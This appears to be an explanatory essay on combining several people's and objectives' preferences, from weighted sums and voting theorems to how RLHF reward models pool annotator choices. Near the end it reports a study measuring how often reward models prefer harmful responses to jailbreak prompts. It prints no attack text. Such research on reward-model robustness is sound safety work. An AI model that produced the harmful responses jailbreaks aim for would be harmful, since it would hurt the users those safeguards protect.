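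We can picture the decision as a table with a row for each person and a column for each objective. The friends could turn each row into one utility and then combine the utilities. They could instead agree on a single set of weights for the objectives and then choose as one person would. Or they could each pick a favourite holiday and then vote.

Suppose options A, B and C from the first example are holidays, with scores for sun and museums of (10, 1), (6, 4) and (4.5, 4.5). Nina weights sun at 0.9 and museums at 0.1. Omar and Petra each weight sun at 0.2 and museums at 0.8.

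| Holiday | Nina | Omar | Petra | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | **14.7** | 71 |
| B | 5.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14.6 | **112** |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 91 |

A wins if the friends' utilities are added, and B wins if they are multiplied. C wins a majority vote because Omar and Petra both like it best. If the friends average their weights instead, A wins narrowly, because sun gets a weight of 0.433 and A starts to win at 3/7 (about 0.429).

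### When does the order matter?

Averaging the weights and adding the utilities both pick A because they are the same calculation. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be the weight that person *i* puts on objective *j*, and let *x*ⱼ be an option's score on that objective. With *n* people, the average utility is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ = Σⱼ ((1/*n*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ) *x*ⱼ

The left side calculates each person's utility and averages the results. The right side averages the weights on each objective and applies them to the scores. Both sides add up the same terms in a different order, so they are equal as long as everyone uses a weighted sum of the same scores. The same proof works if some people count for more than others. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest using the average weights as a default compromise, from which people can try to negotiate something better.

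If the friends combine their utilities by multiplying them, the result depends on whether they average their weights first. If they do, all three have the same utility, which is 4.90 for A, 4.87 for B and 4.50 for C. Multiplying three identical numbers doesn't change the ranking, so A wins. But averaging the weights hides how little Omar and Petra get from A. If the friends multiply their own utilities instead, those low values for A make B win.

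A non-linear rule doesn't always cause such disagreements. If a group multiplies scores across both objectives and people, the result is one product and the order doesn't matter. The disagreement in the holiday example comes from adding across one and multiplying across the other. Mathematicians use the term "generalised bisymmetry" for the requirement that both orders agree on a two-by-two table. Kocsis (2009) discusses its continuous, strictly monotonic solutions, which use "quasi-sums", functions that become sums once we rescale the inputs and the output. A product of positive scores is a quasi-sum because its logarithm is a sum. So a designer who wants both orders to agree on every table has to use a rule that becomes a single sum after rescaling.

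### Weights that add up to one

Nina's weights of 0.9 and 0.1 describe the same preferences as weights of 9 and 1. Making everyone's weights add up to one may look like bookkeeping, but it decides how much each person counts. It implies that one extra point on both sun and museums is worth exactly as much to Nina as to Omar. Other conventions would describe each friend's preferences equally well:

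| Convention | Nina's weights | Omar's and Petra's weights | Average weights | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.43, 0.57 | A |
| Sun has a weight of 1 | 1, 0.11 | 1, 4 | 1, 2.70 | B |
| Museums have a weight of 1 | 9, 1 | 0.25, 1 | 3.17, 1 | A |

Giving sun a weight of 1 assumes that a point of sun is worth the same to all three friends. Analysts make a similar assumption about money when they express everyone's weights as willingness to pay. Someone rich, who would pay a lot for a good museum, then gets more influence over the museums. Both conventions are normalisation methods and, like the methods for putting objectives on a common scale, they need to be justified.

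### Compromises between two people at a time

The people involved can also agree among themselves on how much weight each of them gets. *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria* (Baucells and Sarin, 2002) describes a way to do this without bringing more than two people together at a time. It extends the Pareto condition from individuals to groups, so that if two groups with no members in common both prefer one option to another, the combined group must prefer it too. By Harsanyi's theorem, each pair's utility is then a weighted average of the two members' utilities, so the pair only has to agree on their relative weight.

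Suppose a company's marketing department would pay $10 million to launch a product six months earlier and its research department would pay $5 million. If they compromise on $8 million, that one agreement is enough to determine how much each department's utility counts, and all their other trade-offs follow.

Baucells and Sarin use lotteries to show why the other trade-offs can't be negotiated separately. On a scale where $1,000 has a utility of 1, one person gives $200 a utility of 0.20 and $500 a utility of 0.50. A second person gives them 0.40 and 0.75. If the pair agrees on 0.55 for $500, the first person's utility must make up 80% of the weighted average, so the pair must give $200 a utility of 0.24. Suppose they choose 0.32 instead. Both people prefer a 60% chance of $500 to a lottery with a 75% chance of $200 and a 12% chance of $1,000. The expected utilities are 0.30 and 0.27 for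 the first person, and 0.45 and 0.42 for the second. But the pair would prefer the second lottery, by 0.36 to 0.33.

For larger groups, the compromises can be chained like exchange rates. If we know how Ann's utility converts into Bob's and Bob's into Carol's, we can multiply the two rates to convert Ann's into Carol's. A group of *n* people therefore needs only *n* − 1 compromises, provided they connect everyone. In one of Baucells and Sarin's examples, four people weight three attributes. For the first attribute, Persons 1 and 2 agree on a weight of 0.22, and Persons 1 and 3 agree on 0.12. Persons 3 and 4 agree on 0.25 for the third attribute.

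| Person | Weights on the three attributes | Resulting share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 21% |
| Group | 0.21, 0.41, 0.37 | 100% |

Person 3 ends up with very little influence after making most of the concessions in both compromises. The method turns bargaining into weights, and a poor bargainer may not notice how much influence a small concession gives up. Baucells and Sarin recommend showing both people everything their compromise implies and letting them revise it. They leave open whether the choice of pairs systematically affects the result. The method still involves comparisons between people, and Baucells and Sarin don't claim otherwise.

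People may disagree about the scores as well as the weights. Suppose two people have equal influence. One puts a weight of 0.9 on safety and gives a design a safety score of 1, while the other puts a weight of 0.1 on safety and gives it a score of 0. Safety adds 0.9 to the first person's utility and nothing to the second's, an average of 0.45. Averaging the weights and scores separately and then multiplying would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Baucells and Sarin prove that we can still write the group's utility as a weighted sum of group scores, but each person's score must count in proportion to the weight they put on that objective. The group's safety score is therefore 0.9.

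This is reasonable if the disagreement is about taste, such as the beauty of a landscape. It is a bad way to settle a disagreement about facts, because caring more about accidents doesn't make someone better at predicting them. In that case the group could follow another of Baucells and Sarin's suggestions and let independent experts provide the scores while the committee decides only the weights.

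Group scores may not exist if objectives interact. Suppose each person's utility includes the product of a quality score and a timing score, and people disagree about both. Multiplying the group's average scores would multiply one person's quality score by another's timing score, a term that appears in nobody's utility. The group then has to combine each person's objectives into a single utility before it combines utilities across people.

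### Whose utility counts?

Rădulescu and colleagues classify problems with several agents and several objectives by who receives the rewards and whose utility counts. The table gives examples for each type.

| | One shared utility | Each agent's own utility | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives the same rewards | A football team | Friends choosing a holiday | A traffic system judged on pollution and fair waiting times |
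| Each agent receives different rewards | – | Agents selling different resources on a market | An auction that should be fair to its bidders |

One cell is empty because agents who receive different rewards have different utilities, even if they value rewards identically.

Social choice applies in the last column, where somebody judges the result for everyone. The friends are in the middle column if each wants the best holiday for themselves, and in the last if a travel agent wants to find them a fair one. In this scheme, a social welfare function can depend directly on the rewards, such as the level of pollution, as well as on people's utilities. The rules that Arrow and Sen studied don't allow this.

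Without a social welfare function, agents have to negotiate or find an arrangement that nobody wants to leave, and such an arrangement may not exist. The survey reports a proof by Igarashi and Roijers about people forming teams, where each team earns a list of rewards. Even with two objectives and almost identical weights, there are cases where some people want to switch teams however the teams are formed. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, found that some games have no Nash equilibrium when agents apply non-linear utilities to their average payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing strategy alone.

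*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a problem from the last column in which the agents also have to learn what their actions do. Each action produces a list of rewards, each agent turns the list into a utility with its own weights, and the aim is to maximise the product of the agents' utilities. Because an agent observes the whole list, it can work out how much its neighbours would have valued the result. In a test with four agents and five actions, losses kept accumulating at a steady rate if Wang and Xu removed these calculations or stopped agents from sharing estimates. This is a practical reason to keep the scores separate, since one observation can then inform estimates of several people's utilities.

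Wang and Xu also compare this aim with the easier one of choosing Pareto-optimal actions. They prove that over *T* rounds the total loss grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4) for the product and √*T* for Pareto optimality. For 10,000 rounds, these are 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants. Wang and Xu attribute the gap to fairness, but the two losses measure different things. An agent that always takes the same lopsided action has no loss by the Pareto standard if nothing dominates that action. The proofs give only upper limits, although Wang and Xu argue that the *T*^(3/4) rate is unavoidable.

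### Committees as utility functions

Many groups have a rule for approving proposals but never discuss weights. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, ask what utility function would make one person behave like such a group. They compare unanimity, where every member must approve a project, with polyarchy, where one member's approval is enough.

In their model, members approve a project if its utility to them plus a random error is above zero. With the usual assumption about the error, someone with utility *u* approves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). If two members judge independently, the probability that both approve is the product of their probabilities. Csaszar and Eklund then solve for the utility that would give a single person the same chance of approving:

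*u* = −ln(e^(−*u*₁) + e^(−*u*₂) + e^(−*u*₁−*u*₂))

This is close to the lowest of *u*₁, *u*₂ and their sum. The sum matters when both members dislike a project, because a unanimous committee is then less likely to approve it than either member would be alone. For polyarchy, all the minus signs disappear, and the result is close to the highest of the three. Neither rule averages the members' utilities, although some marketing researchers had assumed that groups do.

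Unanimity can also favour options that nobody strongly prefers. In Csaszar and Eklund's example, half of a university department wants to hire theorists and the other half wants empiricists. Unanimity favours candidates who fall between the two, but even the most acceptable candidate has only about a 20% chance of approval.

They argue that unanimity makes groups averse to risk and polyarchy makes them seek it. Suppose the members' utilities for a result *x* are 5 + *x* and −5 + 3*x*, and a bet wins or loses 10 with equal probability. By their calculation, the unanimous committee values the bet the same as a certain loss of 2.5, and the polyarchy values it the same as a certain gain of 4.4. The committee would need a 73% chance of winning to accept the bet, and the polyarchy would need only 11%.

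But this calculation applies the group's utility function to each outcome before averaging. Both members' utilities are linear, so neither cares about risk. If they vote on the bet itself, each treats it like a guaranteed result of 0, and so does the group under either rule. For the group to have a 50% chance of approving the bet, the chance of winning must then be about 58% under unanimity and 25% under polyarchy. Unanimity is still stricter, but the difference is much smaller and has nothing to do with attitudes to risk.

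Csaszar and Eklund combine people's chances of approving a project, which avoids comparing their utilities. The random error in each member's judgment then sets the scale of that member's utilities, so members who judge projects more consistently have utilities further from zero. This is fine for predicting what a committee will do, but it gives no reason to think a committee should decide this way.

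### Why people exaggerate

Unlike objectives, people can misreport their weights to get the holiday they prefer. If the friends average their weights and Omar claims a weight of 0.18 on sun instead of 0.2, the average falls to 0.427, just below 3/7. B then wins instead of A, and Omar's true utility rises from 2.8 to 4.4. Nina could respond by claiming a weight of 1, which makes A win again, and Omar could then claim 0, which makes B win again.

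Voting doesn't solve the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that voters can manipulate almost any rule for choosing a winner. As *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2011) states their theorem, no rule can meet all of these conditions if there are at least three options:

- Every option wins for some combination of rankings.
- Nobody can ever get a result they prefer by reporting a false ranking.
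- There is no dictator whose favourite always wins.

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018) proves the theorem much as one proves Arrow's theorem, by shrinking a decisive group until one person is left. In this proof, a group is decisive if an option wins whenever every member ranks it first.

The theorem would matter little if opportunities to manipulate were extremely rare, but *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) shows that they are not when there are three options. Unless a rule is close to a dictatorship or almost never lets a third option win, even a random lie by a random voter has a non-negligible chance of helping that voter.

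Similar problems arise when a rule must produce a whole ranking instead of a single winner. Suppose people want the group's ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs of options as possible. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that, with an even number of people and enough options, no rule can meet all three of these conditions: nobody gains by lying, unanimity is respected, and everyone is treated equally. The proof doesn't extend to all odd numbers of people, and the paper presents rules that meet the conditions for four options and three or five people.

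Randomising the rule helps only a little. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), Gibbard showed in 1977 that a randomised rule that is immune to lying must be a mixture of rules that each either depend on one voter or allow only two possible winners. If it must also respect unanimity, it has to pick a voter at random and follow their ranking. The three friends would then get A a third of the time, C two thirds of the time, and never B.

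The friends can do better by using the median of their weights instead of the average. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that people could have any ranking. With two objectives and weighted sums, the chosen holiday never gets better for Omar as the group's weight moves further from his in either direction. The median weight on sun is 0.2, so C wins. Nina gains nothing by lying, because the median stays at 0.2 whatever weight she claims, and Omar and Petra already get their favourite. The drawback is that the strength of Nina's preference no longer affects the result.

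With three or more objectives, the medians may not add up to one. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) solves this problem for people dividing a budget. It adds artificial votes to the real ones and raises the artificial votes together until the medians add up to the whole budget. People then have no reason to lie if they want the result to be as close as possible to their own proposal. That assumption about what people want suits budgets better than weights, because Omar cares which holiday the weights select, and a small change in the weights may matter a lot to him or not at all.

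These rules can also be far from dividing the budget fairly. De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) discovered other truthful rules in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, but proved that the known limits on fairness also apply to any of them that are continuous and treat all people and all alternatives alike.

### What payments can repair

Payments can give people a reason to report honestly while the group still chooses the option with the highest total utility. Suppose the friends' utilities are in hundreds of pounds, and each friend must pay an outsider the amount by which their report lowers the other two's total. Omar and Petra would choose C without Nina and get a total of 9.0. With her, the group chooses A and they get 5.6, so Nina pays 3.4. Omar pays nothing if he is honest, because the other two would choose A anyway. If he exaggerates to get B, the total for Nina and Petra falls from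 11.9 to 10.2, so he pays 1.7. B is worth only 1.6 more to him than A, so he does better by telling the truth.

Payments can make a rule truthful if it maximises a sum of people's utilities, but they work for few other rules. *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010) describes a theorem that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979. It applies when there are at least three options, each option can win, and people may value the options in any way. Under those conditions, payments can make a rule truthful only if it maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities plus a fixed bonus for each option. Payments therefore can't, in general, make a rule truthful if it maximises the product or the minimum of people's utilities. This is a separate argument for adding up people's utilities, but it gives no reason to add up one person's objectives, because objectives can't lie.

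The utilities in Roberts's theorem are amounts of money, and a pound may matter more to Omar than to Nina. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the theorem to some cases where the value of money isn't proportional to the amount, provided that nobody loses by taking part and nobody receives a subsidy. The rule must then maximise a weighted sum of what people are willing to pay, which still favours those who can afford to pay more.

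Payments also require people to state their utilities exactly, as Rădulescu and colleagues point out, and the system has to find the best plan or something very close to it. Their example of road maintenance suits these requirements better than a holiday does. A road authority asks contractors for plans and wants to limit both costs and traffic delays. Contractors know their costs fairly precisely, and suitable payments make it worthwhile to report those costs honestly whatever weight the authority puts on delays. The authority can therefore look at the best plans for different weights before it decides.

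The same problem arises when several groups train one language model. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), each group reports how much it values possible outputs, and training tries to maximise a measure of total welfare. Without payments, groups usually gain by misreporting, for example by understating how much they like their second choice so that the model produces their first choice more often. Where payments are impractical, a designer may have to accept a weaker standard, such as the one in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which lets people gain from lying only up to a small fixed amount.

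## What rule is applied when a utility function is learned from many people's choices?

Companies that train chatbots usually show an annotator a prompt and two responses and ask which response is better, rather than asking for utilities or weights. They repeat this with many annotators and prompts, then fit a single utility function, the reward model, to all the answers. They then train the chatbot further to produce responses with high rewards. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

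The fitting usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. If responses *x* and *y* have rewards *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*), the predicted probability that an annotator chooses *x* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))))

When the rewards are equal, the predicted split is even. When *x*'s reward is one point higher, 73% are predicted to choose *x*. The program adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, the sum of ln(1 + e^(−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)))) over all comparisons.

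This formula does not record who made each choice. When annotators disagree, the program still has to give each response one reward, so pooling their choices is an aggregation rule even if nobody meant to choose one.

### Why pooling gives the Borda count

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. If they compare every pair equally often, the best fit gives Z a reward of 0, X 1.24 and Y 1.55.

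| Comparison | Share who choose the first response | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 60% | 42% |
| X or Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y or Z | 100% | 82% |

Y comes first, although most people prefer X to Y. No set of rewards could match all three shares. Matching the first two would require X's reward to be 0.41 higher than both Y's and Z's. Y and Z would then have equal rewards, even though everyone prefers Y to Z.

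The fit does match each response's total win rate. X's actual win rates add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and its predicted rates to 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.2. The actual and predicted totals are both 1.4 for Y and both 0.4 for Z. The totals have to match because if a response won more or less often than predicted, raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. A response with a higher reward also has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the rewards must rank the responses by total win rate, as the Borda count does.

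Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, equally frequent pairs, and a model flexible enough to give every response any reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

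Pooling therefore shares the Borda count's weakness that removing one option can change how the others rank. If Z is removed, X beats Y by 60% to 40% and gets the higher reward, although no one has changed their mind about X and Y.

A response's score also depends on how often each response appears. Halpern and colleagues give a more general version of the theorem, in which a response's score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn response. If X and Y are equally common in the example, Y scores higher than X only when Z makes up more than a fifth of the draws. A chatbot that often produces Z can therefore change the order of X and Y.

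An election has a fixed list of candidates, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes while annotators are still comparing them. A model may also word one answer in dozens of ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, so that near-copies share their influence. This remedy still requires someone to decide how to measure the distance between two responses.

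Some developers replace conflicting labels with the majority's choice before fitting the utility function. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which counts each option's majority wins. X would then come first because it beats both Y and Z. Replacing the labels would therefore change the winner, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

It isn't obvious that X should win, because 40 per cent of people like X least and nobody ranks Y last. If each step in a ranking is worth one point of utility, Y averages 1.4 and X averages 1.2. The Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable responses, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness.

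### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

When any reward can be assigned to each response, pooling at least respects unanimous preferences. But a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates rewards from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of its numerical features. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, but with different weights.

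The first condition tested, Pareto optimality, requires respecting unanimous preferences. Under the second, pairwise majority consistency, if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and some set of weights produces it, the reward model must produce it too.

The paper's main theorem covers rules that minimise a loss depending on how far the rejected response's reward exceeds the chosen one's. Such a rule violates both conditions in some cases if the loss can fall below its value at zero and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. The Bradley–Terry loss has these properties.

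An example modelled on theirs has four responses with two features:

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| *b* | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *d* | −2 | 3 |

Two-thirds of the annotators rank the options by the sum of the two features, which gives the order *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*. The rest want as little of the first feature as possible. Both groups prefer *d* to *c* but disagree about every other pair. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best fit gives the first feature about twice the weight of the second (0.35 and 0.18 per thousand points). This puts *d* slightly below *c*, although everyone prefers *d*. The comparisons with *a* and *b* involve much larger differences, so they determine the weights, and misordering *c* and *d* barely affects the loss.

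The mistake does little harm here because *c* and *d* are almost equally good for everyone. It would be more serious if the two differed greatly in some respect that few other comparisons covered.

Fitting the weights to majority verdicts instead of individual choices restores pairwise majority consistency. But Ge and colleagues prove that no rule using only majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features. Their rule meets both conditions. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From these, it chooses a ranking whose top response has the most majority wins, then fills second place the same way, and so on. They present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim it outperforms existing methods.

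More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than people, as the voters. Unanimity matters more here because three principles often agree about a pair of responses, while thousands of annotators almost never do.

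Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted sum of features respects every unanimous preference if at least two voters differ and the comparisons all have the same length and cover all directions of difference evenly. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but may need new comparisons to cover all directions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the fitting algorithm instead of the data, and reports fewer violations of both conditions than the usual fit on synthetic and real data.

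Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable. If 51% of the votes favour one direction and 49% another, the condition requires the reward model to follow the first completely. A small change in the votes would then reverse the whole ranking.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

A different criticism is that choices don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 1.2 points, but users prefer the answer without the grant in 80% of comparisons, so a pooled reward model learns to leave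 it out.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large such losses can be. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the probability of a person choosing *x* over *y* follows the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in utility multiplied by β. A larger β means that people more reliably choose the response they prefer. The distortion of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility that the rule achieves.

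If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For large β, this expression is about β/2. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of the Borda count is at most the square of this expression, and show that the distortion can reach about β when β is large.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
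|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

Some loss is unavoidable because a strong preference can affect someone's choices only slightly more than a moderate one. Suppose β is 5, a fifth of people get a utility of 1 from response *a* and 0 from every other response, and the rest get 0 from *a* and 0.1 from every other response. When *a* is compared with another response, the minority chooses *a* 99.3% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, so *a* wins almost exactly half its comparisons. The other responses also split evenly against each other, so no rule can identify *a* as better, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of every other response is 0.08.

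These results average utility across people, so everyone's utility must be in a common unit. The model sets that unit by assuming that everyone has the same β and the same range from 0 to 1, although some people may choose more erratically than others.

The limits on distortion get worse for RLHF when developers also keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, most comparisons involve a response that the original chatbot almost never gives. Fitting those comparisons accurately makes the fit less accurate for the two responses that the chatbot can realistically choose between. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion may have no limit.

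The same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between language models. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked model might be much less useful on average than another, especially because the site compares new and highly ranked models more often.

One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is strongly and evenly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences depend on features, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed across the population. A developer could then maximise the sum, the Nash product or any other social welfare function.

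### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose replacing the single reward with a rule that can choose at random. The rule compares two lotteries over responses by drawing one response from each and asking a random person which they prefer. A lottery is maximal if it wins at least half the time against every other lottery, counting ties as half a win.

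In the example with X, Y and Z, the maximal lottery always picks X, whether or not Z is available, because X beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. If three people instead have the rankings X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y, the lottery picks each response a third of the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that a developer can find a maximal lottery by looking for the policy whose lowest win rate against any single response is as high as possible. An existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, has nearly the same objective and gives the same result if indifferent people choose at random. This method doesn't need a reward model that ranks all the responses, because it trains the chatbot to win comparisons against other possible policies.

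The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using 2,048 simulated choices between colours. The simulated population had the same preferences as in the earlier example, with blue as X, red as Y and green as Z. RLHF made the model answer "red" almost every time, but the model switched to "blue" when the researchers removed green. A method based on maximal lotteries gave "blue" in both cases. When the preferences formed a cycle, RLHF settled on one colour arbitrarily, while the other method gave each colour about a third of the time. The experiment confirms that the theory describes real training, but it provides little evidence about how either method handles long answers to difficult questions.

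Gölz and colleagues provide a stronger argument for maximal lotteries. They prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any rule can guarantee, for any set of utilities, any original chatbot and any limit on how far training may change it. But the guarantee concerns only the worst case. In the X, Y, Z example with equal steps, the maximal lottery picks X, which has an average utility of 1.2, while the Borda count picks Y, which has 1.4. Under the maximal lottery, the 40% who like X least would also get X every time.

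Maximal lotteries are less suitable for one person's objectives. In Gaertner's example, three of the four car designs formed a majority cycle, so the maximal lottery would pick one of the three at random. A random choice might be fair to voters, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know which design is best.

### Keeping groups and objectives apart

A chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same response. If a company knew which people preferred X and which preferred Y, it could give each group its favourite. Halpern and colleagues describe several methods that train a separate reward model for each group of annotators.

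*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) covers overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. Its method keeps one lottery for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. Each new comparison updates every group that includes the person who made it. With enough comparisons, each group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If a group's members all share a favourite response that the training limits allow, the group's distortion approaches 1, the value at which nothing is lost.

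The tests used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, and ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" that a language model produced while playing different characters. The learning program received only one simulated comparison per person. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lotteries for groups | **1.08** | **1.07** |
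| Same method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing uniformly at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, both methods that ignored groups did worse for the worst-off group than choosing at random. They raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups. The gains from using groups are probably larger here than for arbitrary groups, because Brodkey and colleagues used part of the data to find groups with distinctive tastes. The approach can't help when everyone has to share one result, such as a public policy.

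Objectives are different again, because one response has to satisfy all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a set of comparisons in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
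|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pooled model scored the harmful response higher about a quarter of the time, since a harmful answer is often more "helpful" than a refusal. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each response, then judged the response by a score near the bottom of its range. This penalises responses on which the two objectives conflict, even if nobody recorded which question each annotator was answering.

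If those records exist, a developer can combine the two separate models by an explicit rule. For example, the developer could reject any response that the harmlessness model scores below a threshold, then use the helpfulness model to rank the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention combining separate models but don't test it, so their results show the drawbacks of pooling but not how much an explicit rule would help.

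An explicit rule also needs comparable scales, which Bradley–Terry rewards don't provide. Their zero is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every reward changes none of the predictions, and their unit depends on how much annotators agree. Suppose 90% of annotators find one response safer and 60% find the other more helpful. The first then leads by 2.2 points on harmlessness, and the second by 0.4 points on helpfulness. A plain sum would favour the safer response by a wide margin, even though agreement about which response is safer doesn't measure how much safety matters.

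*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends separate procedures for separate dimensions of quality. It acknowledges that this leaves open how to weight the dimensions, but argues that a single reward already contains implicit weights. In a pooled model, these weights depend partly on how many comparisons of each kind the company collected. Doubling the number of helpfulness comparisons would give helpfulness more influence, even if nobody had decided that it mattered more.

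### When ordinary pooling is reasonable

Pooling is simple and lets one reward model learn from thousands of people who each make a few choices. The developer doesn't need to know anything about these people or decide which groups count.

Treating disagreement as noise also makes sense if annotators are trying to apply one shared standard. Someone checking whether a summary is accurate may misread a sentence, and averaging many judgements reduces the effect of such mistakes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, those who provide evidence about some fact, and those who have the authority to decide what the chatbot should do. Treating disagreement as noise suits the first group, but it is much harder to defend when annotators' own values are supposed to count.

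Siththaranjan and colleagues make this defence precise. Suppose each judgement of a response equals its average utility plus a random error, and the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response. If small errors in either direction are possible, pooling ranks the responses by average utility. The grants example violates this assumption because opinions about the grant information vary far more than opinions about other content.

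Developers can check the assumption against their data. In the X, Y, Z example, most people choose X over Y, so if the disagreement were only random error of this kind, X would beat Z at least as often as Y does. In fact, Y always beats Z, and X beats Z only 60% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method also tests the assumption by estimating the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves. In one version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the researchers pooled them. A developer who finds such a drop can go back to separate reward models if there is a record of which question each annotator answered.
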